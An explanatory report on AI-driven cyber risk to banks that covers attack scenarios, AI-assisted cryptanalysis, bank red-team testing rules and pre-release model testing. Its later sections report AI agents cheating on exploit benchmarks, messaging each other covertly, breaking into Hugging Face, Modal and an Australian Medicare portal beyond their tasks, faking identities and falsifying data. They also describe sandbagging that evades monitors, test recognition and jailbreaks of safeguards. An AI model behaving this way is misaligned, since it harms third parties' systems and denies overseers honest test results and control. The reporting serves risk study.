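A provider can also interrupt its customers' business by defending itself. In March 2020, Finastra, which supplies payment services to banks, disconnected its servers after an apparent ransomware attack, and some customers lost access to payments. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes similar risks from precautionary shutdowns and from suppliers that cannot help all their clients at once. It also warns that, even if AI cannot reliably break into well-defended targets, a larger flow of vulnerabilities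 could threaten stability because hurried patches can cause outages.

Small banks matter more in this kind of attack than their size suggests. Eisenbach and colleagues found that an attack on some group of US banks with less than $10 billion in assets each could have impaired at least one of the largest institutions on 9% of the days they studied. For banks with less than $50 billion each, the figure was 40%. Cheap AI agents make it more practical to attack a whole group of banks.

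A small lender may be safer on a well-maintained cloud service than on its own systems. Relying on shared providers may therefore lead to fewer failures overall, but with a higher risk that many happen at once.

### The ESRB's scenarios

The ESRB's note on frontier AI describes three hypothetical scenarios in order of severity. It assigns them no probabilities and says they are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

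In the mildest scenario, the financial system as a whole keeps working, but criminals use AI to steal from smaller banks, other financial firms and crypto platforms. Authorities have to wind down or restructure one bank, and several crypto firms lose so much that some go bankrupt. Customers of small banks move their deposits to larger ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which makes their funding more expensive.

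In the middle scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models for themselves and use them to spy on large EU banks and financial authorities. Within three months, their intelligence services have hidden access to most of these institutions. Payments continue normally, but European banks gradually lose business to foreign competitors that know their plans.

Only the most severe scenario amounts to a financial crisis. In it, a hostile state breaks into payment, clearing and settlement systems and disrupts them all at once, while a disinformation campaign frightens the public. The state also leaks its AI model to criminals and hacktivists, who join the attack. Backup arrangements fail, and the EU financial sector suffers severe short- and long-term damage.

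The known cases in South Korea and India most resemble the mildest scenario, on a much smaller scale. The severe scenario would occur only if the intelligence services misjudged the target, the attackers kept enough of their access hidden, and the backups were inadequate. Thieves would also have little reason to attempt it, since they need the payment system to work to move stolen money.

### Cryptography as a shared dependency

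Almost all banks rely on the same few cryptographic algorithms. Public-key algorithms such as RSA help a customer's browser set up a secure connection to the bank and let computers check the digital signatures on payment messages and software updates. If attackers could break one of these algorithms, every institution that used it would be exposed. A bank could not fix this alone, because both ends of a connection have to switch to a new algorithm. AI-assisted research produced several relevant results in 2026, though none is publicly known to let anyone forge a bank's payments.

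RSA is secure only while nobody can work out which two prime numbers were multiplied to make a key. The largest key publicly broken this way had been 829 bits long since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, so the records seem to come more from engineering than from new mathematics.

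Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1024-bit keys. By the standard formula for the best known method, breaking a 1024-bit key takes roughly 30 times as much computing as breaking an 896-bit key. Breaking a 2048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes about a billion times as much as breaking a 1024-bit key. The records are therefore a problem for banks that still have 1024-bit keys in old equipment, but they do not threaten ordinary online banking.

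A large enough quantum computer could break RSA even with long keys, so governments and companies are moving to new algorithms designed to resist one. HAWK, a digital signature scheme of this kind, was a candidate US standard and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no bank had to replace anything, but other new schemes may have weaknesses that AI could find as quickly.

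On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main US post-quantum standards. Three support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows much more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the ML-KEM or ML-DSA standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum algorithms. The US standards agency NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

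In a separate warning in early December, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems already in use, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The NSA also called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

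Both descriptions could be accurate if the attack is expensive, works only on some systems or needs further development. Outsiders cannot tell which, because officials have published so little. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice research, but would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needs a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

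In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but urged businesses to adopt new algorithms quickly. Clancy (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns UK firms to act now on quantum security* that the Bank had already pressed British firms to act fast. The danger the discovery poses to banks depends largely on timing. Banks can replace a weak algorithm in an orderly way if they have a few years. If a practical attack became public first, they might have to switch off services they could no longer secure.

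### Do the warnings fit the record?

In May 2026 the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* warned that extreme losses from a cyber incident could make it hard for banks to raise money, threaten their solvency and disrupt wider markets. The IMF acknowledged that advanced AI hacking abilities were not yet widely available and that specialised financial software was harder to attack than open-source code. Those abilities have since become more available, as the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in July. Specialised financial software may still be harder to attack, because AISI's cyber ranges did not include a bank's payment server and so did not test this.

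In the IMF's longer note, published in June, Adrian and colleagues cite a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's payment system and a February 2025 outage of TARGET, the euro area's equivalent, as evidence that operational problems can spread to core markets. Neither incident caused a crisis, so both also show that the financial system can survive a short interruption of its most important services.

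In August the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 countries, warned that frontier AI could change the "speed, scale and economics" of cyber risk. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, said this could undermine confidence across markets, especially because so many firms rely on a few outside providers (Infosecurity Magazine, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He also called on authorities to support the safe release of AI models (FSB, 2026).

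These warnings are not fully independent of one another. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, whose July report used nearly the same phrase. That report cites the IMF's analysis, and both the Bank and the ESRB rely on AISI's tests. The institutions agree on how an attack could spread, but none has published a measured probability that it will.

Past incidents give some reason to doubt that an AI-assisted attack would cause a financial crisis. The ESRB says that most cyber incidents in finance have been local and did not impair the wider system. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was the closest to a test of what happens when shared software fails everywhere at once. The ESRB describes it as the largest operational incident in history, but although it was costly, it did not cause a financial crisis.

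The CrowdStrike outage showed that banks can survive a broad failure with a known cause, but a deliberate attack would be much harder to recover from. CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the faulty update and told customers how to repair their machines, and the update did not alter any bank's records. An attacker could hide the cause, corrupt the backups and strike again during the repairs.

The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* calls cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability" than before. It cites more sophisticated AI agents, better open-weight models and greater reliance on common providers. The Bank also says the UK financial system has been resilient, but it bases this mainly on how the system coped with volatile markets, which is weak evidence that it would withstand a cyberattack on payments.

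The Bank sees a growing risk that several financial weaknesses could cause trouble at once. *When It Rains, It Pours* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2025) notes that research has mostly treated cyberattacks and financial conditions as independent. But a hostile state could wait until banks were already short of cash, when an outage they would normally survive might start a run.

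## How are banks tested, and what do supervisors now ask of them?

Regulators in Britain and the EU have the largest banks hire attackers to try to break into their live systems. These tests keep finding ordinary weaknesses, such as poor passwords and missing patches. But each test takes about a year, and a bank may go three years between tests, while AI models gain new abilities within months. In 2026 supervisors responded mainly by telling banks to apply existing rules faster.

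### How a test works

A threat-led penetration test is a simulated attack on a bank's live systems, modelled on the criminals or states most likely to target that bank. While an ordinary penetration test often looks for technical flaws in a single system, a threat-led test also covers staff and procedures, and shows whether the bank's defenders notice an intruder. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the steps for EU tests.

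A small control team inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from almost everyone else. Within six months of the authority's notice, the bank must propose which critical functions the attackers will target, and its management body must approve them. An outside intelligence firm then typically spends about four weeks studying who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it. The bank picks at least three attack scenarios from this work. One may be based on an invented future threat, but since the attacks in South Korea, a bank could include an AI-run attack as a real threat.

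The hired attackers, called the red team, then have at least 12 weeks to reach agreed goals inside the bank's systems. The defenders, called the blue team, do not know that the attack is a test. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the test still covers the later stages. Real attackers can take longer, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves did. The control team can suspend the test if it threatens data or services.

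Afterwards the bank tells the blue team what happened. Within ten weeks, the two sides replay the attack together and try variations. Once the authority has accepted both sides' reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a repair plan that explains the cause of each weakness and names who will fix it. The authority then certifies that the test followed the rules, which does not mean that the bank is secure.

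A bank that ran the shortest permitted attack but otherwise used all the time allowed would need about 60 weeks, or 14 months, not counting the time the authority takes to approve documents.

### CBEST, TIBER-EU and the EU's resilience act

British regulators have run their own programme, CBEST, since 2014. The average test takes 9 to 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

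The European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began to apply and made such tests compulsory for many large firms. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains that DORA and its technical rules define what a test must achieve, while TIBER-EU describes how to carry it out.

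| | CBEST | TIBER-EU | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Firms that UK regulators select, and some that ask to | Nobody is legally bound by the framework itself | Systemically important banks, large payment firms, major market infrastructures and the largest insurers, unless the authority exempts them |
| How often | When regulators ask, including after an incident | No legal minimum | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
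| How long | 9 to 12 months on average, including about 14 weeks for the penetration-testing phase | Same stages as a DORA test | At least 12 weeks of live attack, plus preparation and review |

For a payment firm, the DORA threshold is €150 billion in transactions in each of the previous two years. Authorities can also require tests of other firms, including crypto companies, if the risk justifies it. The requirement does not cover most small lenders. Britain introduced a second scheme, STAR-FS, in 2024 to extend similar tests to a wider range of firms.

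DORA also allows several banks to test a shared supplier together. This could reveal a weakness that no bank would find alone, but the ECB plans to use such tests only in exceptional cases, when a bank proposes one and the supplier is willing to take part.

### What banks get wrong

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures. The attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test.

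Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had unpatched or inconsistently configured machines, and some gave staff and software more access than they needed. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and on shared drives. Helpdesks sometimes didn't properly check who callers were. The criminal group Scattered Spider has exploited this weakness by persuading helpdesk staff to reset passwords. Inside the networks, poor separation between systems let attackers move around, and badly tuned monitoring missed early signs of the attack.

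The report does not give the number of firms with each weakness, and regulators did not choose the 13 firms at random. It also includes firms' ratings of their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers. These were above the firms' targets in every area, but self-ratings are hard to interpret, so the results of the simulated attacks are better evidence.

Most of these problems make an AI-run attack easier too. An agent that can search thousands of files for passwords benefits more from a forgotten spreadsheet than a person searching by hand does. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that such gaps persist even at some of the world's most heavily regulated institutions.

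### How quickly a test goes out of date

AISI estimates that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow about eightfold during a 14-month test and about 200-fold in the three years between tests. The trend may not last that long, but a bank's intelligence report could be out of date before the red team has finished.

The attackers' speed matters as well as their skill. If a bank's defenders noticed the red team after three days, well before it reached the payment system, that would be a good result against a careful human team. But three days would be too slow against the AI agents that CERT-In described, which went from first entry to final harm within hours.

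The tests are still useful because weak passwords and poor network segmentation still matter when a new AI model comes out. They are also one of the few ways to find out whether defenders react to an unexpected attack. A bank also needs more frequent checks between the full tests, and AI agents could make those affordable.

### How AI testers compare with people

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic comparison, on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals to look for weaknesses and gave AI agents the same task. They compared the professionals' results with the first ten hours of work by their own agent, ARTEMIS (different from ARTEX, the tool in the Korean attacks).

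The better version of ARTEMIS came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It reported 11 weaknesses, nine of them real. A version that ran only on GPT-5 also reported 11, but just six were real. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. ARTEMIS scored higher than the winning professional for the severity of its findings but much lower for their technical difficulty. Most of the other agents did worse than nearly all the professionals, and two refused the task.

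Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, though the version that came second may not have been one of these. At $18 an hour, a ten-hour test every week would cost $9,360 a year. If each test produced 11 reports, staff would also have to weed out between 100 and 260 false ones a year and deal with many repeats.

Frequent testing also helps because any single tester misses a lot. The ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses between them, but nobody found more than 13. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) found that three runs of one AI agent together uncovered nearly twice as many of the known weaknesses as a single run, with relatively few false reports. Other agents found more weaknesses but also made more false reports.

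Lin and colleagues used models from 2025, so today's agents should do better. But in *Beyond Automation*, published in November 2026, an AI agent attacking a test network without human help failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. The study also gave 40 people eight hours each to attack identical copies of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra did far better on AISI's Zero Energy network, but a router mistake there gave it a way past the outer defences. The two studies used different networks and agents, so a bank cannot assume that the agent it buys will perform like the best model in a government test.

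The lowest published prices for AI penetration testing come from a practice network designed to be full of weaknesses. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports that an agent took over four of the network's five machines for about $28.50. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a junior human tester would cost 10 to 21 times as much as an AI system on the same network. It also notes that agents find more there than they would on a real company's network, and that human testers offer judgement and repair advice that agents do not.

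### The risk to live systems

Any tester can damage a live system. A large network scan can slow a service almost as much as a deliberate flood of traffic, and a test attack on a database can change or delete records. An AI agent can make such mistakes faster and on more machines at once. It may also go beyond the agreed targets, as OpenAI's agent did when it broke into Hugging Face.

In the university study, a researcher watched the AI agents at all times and could stop them, while an IT employee monitored the network. No agent left the permitted area. But this supervision could make an agent cost more than a human tester. If one person earning $60 an hour watched each agent, and the $18 an hour covered only the agent, the total would be $78 an hour. AI testing is cheap only if one person can safely watch several agents, or if the bank tests a copy of its systems. A copy is safer but may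 lack some of the real network's weaknesses.

An AI agent also can't simply replace the red team in a DORA test. The rules normally require external teams to have a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The teams must also have insurance and references from earlier work. A qualified team could use AI agents as tools, but its members would still have to control the risks.

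The study did not show whether ARTEMIS could avoid detection, because the university's IT staff knew about it. Continuous AI testing is therefore best at finding technical weaknesses between the full tests. A bank still needs a covert test to find out how its staff respond.

### What supervisors asked for in 2026

In April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large American banks to discuss the threat from Mythos Preview. Wagman, who expects huge losses from AI-enabled fraud, argued that the meeting had focused on the wrong risk.

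Crisanto and colleagues describe the Federal Reserve's later response as a speech and testimony to Congress by Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision. She asked supervisors to talk regularly with banks of all sizes and let them adopt AI in ways that suit their business. A presidential order also created a clearing house, Gold Eagle, to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws across critical industries, including banking.

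On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the British Treasury jointly told firms to act on governance, vulnerabilities, suppliers, access and data protection, and recovery from attacks. In voluntary guidance published in June, a joint group of British authorities and financial firms said it expected the time available to fix vulnerabilities to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours. The FCA also reviewed several firms and found that the discovery of flaws was accelerating faster than firms' ability to respond.

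On 7 July the ECB wrote to the 110 banks it supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October, with staff, money and dates attached. She wanted banks to begin with faster patching, better detection and checks on suppliers, and to protect internet-facing systems first. Banks also had to deal with weaknesses supervisors had already found, including those from a 2024 stress test.

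The ECB said its supervisors would discuss each plan with the bank and monitor progress. It also promised to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. To free up specialists, it moved the deadline for an annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to other inspections case by case.

AFME, which represents banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, asked the ECB to go further and delay inspections and DORA's threat-led tests, because both need the same specialists who are fixing flaws. This is a reasonable argument for a short delay at a bank with urgent repairs. A general delay would be riskier, since supervisors would lose their best evidence of whether the repairs work.

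### Is it enough to apply the old rules faster?

Crisanto and colleagues compared the responses of authorities in eleven jurisdictions and found that they mostly reinforced existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. The authorities want boards to decide faster, banks to patch faster, and critical services to keep running during an attack. Crisanto and colleagues suggest some additions for banks that use AI agents themselves, such as activity logs, limits on what an agent can reach, and human approval for important actions.

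Some authorities have also changed how they supervise. Germany's regulator created a division for targeted IT inspections, which take far less time than full reviews. Hong Kong's regulator is developing a test of how well banks respond to and recover from attacks. Both changes address the slowness of the current system more directly than further letters to chief executives would.

The case for keeping the existing rules is strong. The British tests and the Korean inspections found weaknesses that banks were already supposed to fix. New legislation would also be slow. The EU adopted DORA in December 2022, but it did not apply until January 2025, and the detailed rules for threat-led tests followed that June. A law that EU legislators started writing after Mythos Preview might not apply until several generations of AI models later.

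The ECB's letter tells banks to fix flaws faster, but they may lack the engineers to do so, and old payment systems can be hard to patch. The letter also sets no maximum time for fixing a critical flaw, so two banks could both promise to speed up and still take very different amounts of time. DORA's compulsory tests leave out most small lenders, which have the fewest staff to defend against attacks.

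The existing rules are therefore probably adequate for large banks if supervisors check the results more often. Every few months, they could ask each bank how long it takes to patch internet-facing systems and how quickly it detects a simulated intruder. For small lenders, a short inspection and regular AI-assisted tests of shared suppliers would be more practical than a year-long exercise at each firm.

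## How is a model tested for hacking ability before release, and what do the tests miss?

Before releasing a frontier model, an AI company measures how well the model can hack and how hard its safeguards are to bypass. Outside bodies check parts of this work, sometimes in only a few days. The tests can show that a model is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that it is safe. An attacker may have more money and better tools than the testers, and models increasingly detect that they are being tested. Few tests involve financial systems. Testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a hacking test.

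OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model the company rated at its highest level of cyber risk, so it went through the most demanding version of this process so far.

### The danger threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the set of rules by which the company decides how dangerous a model is and what protection it needs. The company had rated earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for hacking ability. According to OpenAI, a model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it meets either of two conditions:

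- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when it receives only a broad goal.

In August, OpenAI said Astra's early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded that the model had reached that level, at which the framework requires safeguards even while the company is developing the model and using it internally. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public report on the model's abilities and risks, the company encrypted Astra's files, restricted access to them and monitored all of the model's tool use. Astra also had to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it.

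The threshold leaves a lot to judgement because it does not define how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" target must be. The company that wrote it also decides whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's choice of the higher rating is fairly credible, since it delayed the release and so gave the company a commercial reason to choose the lower one. But warnings can also be good publicity, and Crisanto and colleagues report that critics have accused Anthropic of playing up the dangers of Mythos to draw attention to its products.

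### What the model can do

Testers have to distinguish what a model can do from what a user can get it to do with the safeguards on. To measure what the model can do, they remove or loosen the safeguards that make it refuse. The benchmark results that OpenAI published for Astra before its release reflect the looser restrictions that approved defenders get.

Automated benchmarks are quick to repeat, but many use flaws that are already public, so OpenAI also had experts lead tests against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in the browser, escaped its sandbox, and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI's result is stronger evidence for the Critical rating than Irregular's, because Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox in its own test.

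Benchmark scores can be too low or too high. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test, had never been solved by any OpenAI model before July. Some of these tasks may have no solution, in which case failing them is not evidence about a model's ability. Most of the agents in the July incident had already obtained the right answer by cheating, and OpenAI's scoring software did not check whether they had used the intended flaw.

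### What a user can get it to do

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and their results in hacking tests are far apart. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits. Fable 5 has filters that detect hacking requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, so it does about as well as Opus 4.8 in cyber tests. A bank can use the Fable result to estimate how much help a criminal with ordinary customer access would get, and the Mythos result to estimate how much they would get if the safeguards failed.

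The company's policy also affects what help users can get from a model. Anthropic's later model Fable 5.1 has safeguards similar to Fable 5's, but Anthropic lets it search source code for vulnerabilities. That helps a bank check its own programs, but also helps an attacker who has a copy of the code.

Red teams test safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it should refuse. OpenAI used other AI models to write many of them. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar tricks, OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed test sets from an attacking model it had not used in Astra's training. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

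A real attacker can keep trying. OpenAI therefore ran a harder test, in which the attacker adapts to the model's replies and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of *n* attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would work is

1 − 0.915^10 = 59%

This overstates the danger to the public, because the 91.5% covers only the model's own refusals and OpenAI adds filters on top. If the filters stopped 99% of the attempts that got past the model, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall to about 0.8%. Over a thousand attempts it would rise to 57%, but OpenAI would have many opportunities to notice and ban the account before then.

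Skilled testers can get past a model's safeguards. AISI tested the launch version of Fable 5 and within a few hours found a jailbreak that worked for single questions about finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. After about two days it had extended the method to malicious tasks with many steps. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, took five days to get Opus 4.8, protected by an earlier version of Fable's safeguards, to exploit a flaw in Firefox. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that works for almost any request.

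AISI's result is the more worrying of the two because it concerns the version that customers received. The safeguards still stop many criminals, because few are as skilled as AISI's staff. But an organised gang could easily spare two days of expert work, and could then reuse the method or sell it.

More weaknesses appear after release. Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government restricted the model until Anthropic had added a new filter. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and that the filter now blocks it in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, took part in the testing. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the filter would block a new one.

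### Who tests, and on what terms

Company staff do most of the testing, since they have full access to the model and can start before the model is finished. Outside testers depend on the access the company gives them. The table lists the main outside work on GPT-6 Astra and on the July incident.

| Tester | What it examined | Access | Where the results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Astra's attacks on real products | Ran the tests with OpenAI | Its own report |
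| AISI | Whether Astra stays within the limits of a hacking test | Simulated tools and no real network | OpenAI's system card |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage by Astra | Three days | OpenAI's system card |
| METR and Redwood Research | The models' behaviour in the July incident | Independent investigation | Their own report |

Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive people, had fast access to a nearly final version of Astra for two of its three days and could read the reasoning the model wrote while it worked. Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it compared how often Astra recognised tests with how often the older GPT-5.5 did.

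An evaluator that publishes its own report can include findings the company would prefer to leave out. AISI and Irregular have published separate reports on Astra's hacking ability. OpenAI's card includes unwelcome results from AISI and Apollo, but a reader of a company's summary cannot tell what it omits.

OpenAI made the final decision. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then concluded that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model widely but initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. OpenAI warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work at organisations such as banks.

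### Budgets, tools and teamwork

A hacking test shows what a model achieved with a particular token limit and set of tools, so an attacker with more tokens or tools may get further. Aldasoro and colleagues note that AISI allowed 50 million tokens in its capture-the-flag tests, half its limit for an attempt on a cyber range. A state could use many times as many tokens to attack one bank.

The tools used with a model can also improve after its release. Trajectory Labs needed its own supporting software and repeated attempts to get its Firefox exploit. In South Korea, ARTEX turned a cheap DeepSeek model into an attack agent. A company cannot test its model with tools that nobody has built yet, but testers can repeat their tests later, as AISI did with Mythos Preview.

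In the July incident, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone on separate tasks, but they found ways to exchange messages, divided up the work and shared what they discovered. OpenAI says this raised their abilities well beyond what any single agent might have achieved. A test that scores agents one at a time would miss this, and an attacker can connect many agents on purpose.

### When models recognise a test

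Apollo searched Astra's written reasoning for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. It found them in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At the highest effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

A model that recognises when it is being tested may behave better in tests than at work. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere, because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

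OpenAI tried to get around the problem of models recognising tests by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI models. Astra's responses received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of these tasks, and Sol did so in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The improvement therefore does not depend on the tasks where Astra said it suspected a test, but a model can recognise a test without saying so.

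A model that recognises it is being tested could also deliberately do badly to seem less dangerous. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, Astra could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect deliberate underperformance. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this without instructions. Even so, a low score from a model like Astra would be weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be.

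In one AISI test, recognising that it was being tested might have made a model behave worse. AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation that seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked open-source projects that were not part of the task, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

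Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it thought nobody would be hurt. AISI points out that this would be limited reassurance, because in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they went beyond what they were allowed to do.

### Few tests involve financial systems

In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists five tests of hacking ability (ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym) and a cyber range run by AISI. None of the five specifically tests financial systems, and AISI's ranges have no payment server. Smart-contract tests are the main exception, but they do not cover banks.

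Some tests involve payments but don't measure whether a model could rob a bank. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces and counted how often they made transactions the user had not authorised. Astra did this 6.8% of the time and Sol 38.0%. When OpenAI added instructions about when to ask the user first, the rates fell to 4.3% and 7.4%. The tests were deliberately confusing, so the rates should be lower in ordinary use, but the results matter to banks whose customers give AI agents access to their accounts.

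Aldasoro and colleagues suggest encouraging operators of systemically important infrastructure, such as payment systems, to take part in testing new models before release. They do not describe how this would work. An operator could test the step that AISI's ranges leave out by building a disconnected copy of its payment server, with the approval rules and daily reconciliation a real thief would face, and letting the model try to get a forged payment through.

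The main difficulty with testing a model on a realistic copy of an operator's system is secrecy, because the copy would show anyone who obtained it how the real system works. An operator would therefore be reluctant to give it to an AI company. The operator could instead run the test itself and report only how far the model got, but it would also need specialists at short notice, when many of them are busy patching. A few shared tests, run by a central bank for several operators, would probably be more practical than one at every institution.

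### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's July tests were meant to measure the models' maximum ability, so the company ran them without the safeguards in its customers' versions. An unreleased research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, caused most of the damage. When its agents got stuck on very hard ExploitGym tasks, they searched other companies' systems for the answers.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also obtained login details for its live systems and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Fortune (2026) reports that Modal Labs, a cloud company, said an OpenAI agent had got into its systems too. Inside OpenAI,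 the agents read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its customers' data.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, about eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI made the connection the next day, notified Hugging Face, and announced its involvement on 21 July. It published a full technical report on 26 August.

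OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood it, but was slow to notice it. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The staff who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the company resumed its hacking tests a few days later.

OpenAI's tests have reached real systems, and Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release.

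### The Australian Medicare portal

A second case, which happened before the Hugging Face break-in, became public in September. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that someone had asked the agent to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test, and that it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the company was training the model at the time. The model was for internal use only and did not have the company's public safeguards.

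The agent retrieved public and non-public files, read parts of the portal's internal programs and settings, and created a small test file. The portal holds non-sensitive statistics, according to Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

Disclosure was much slower than in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the warning to a public tip inbox, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 23 September and said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach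 of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

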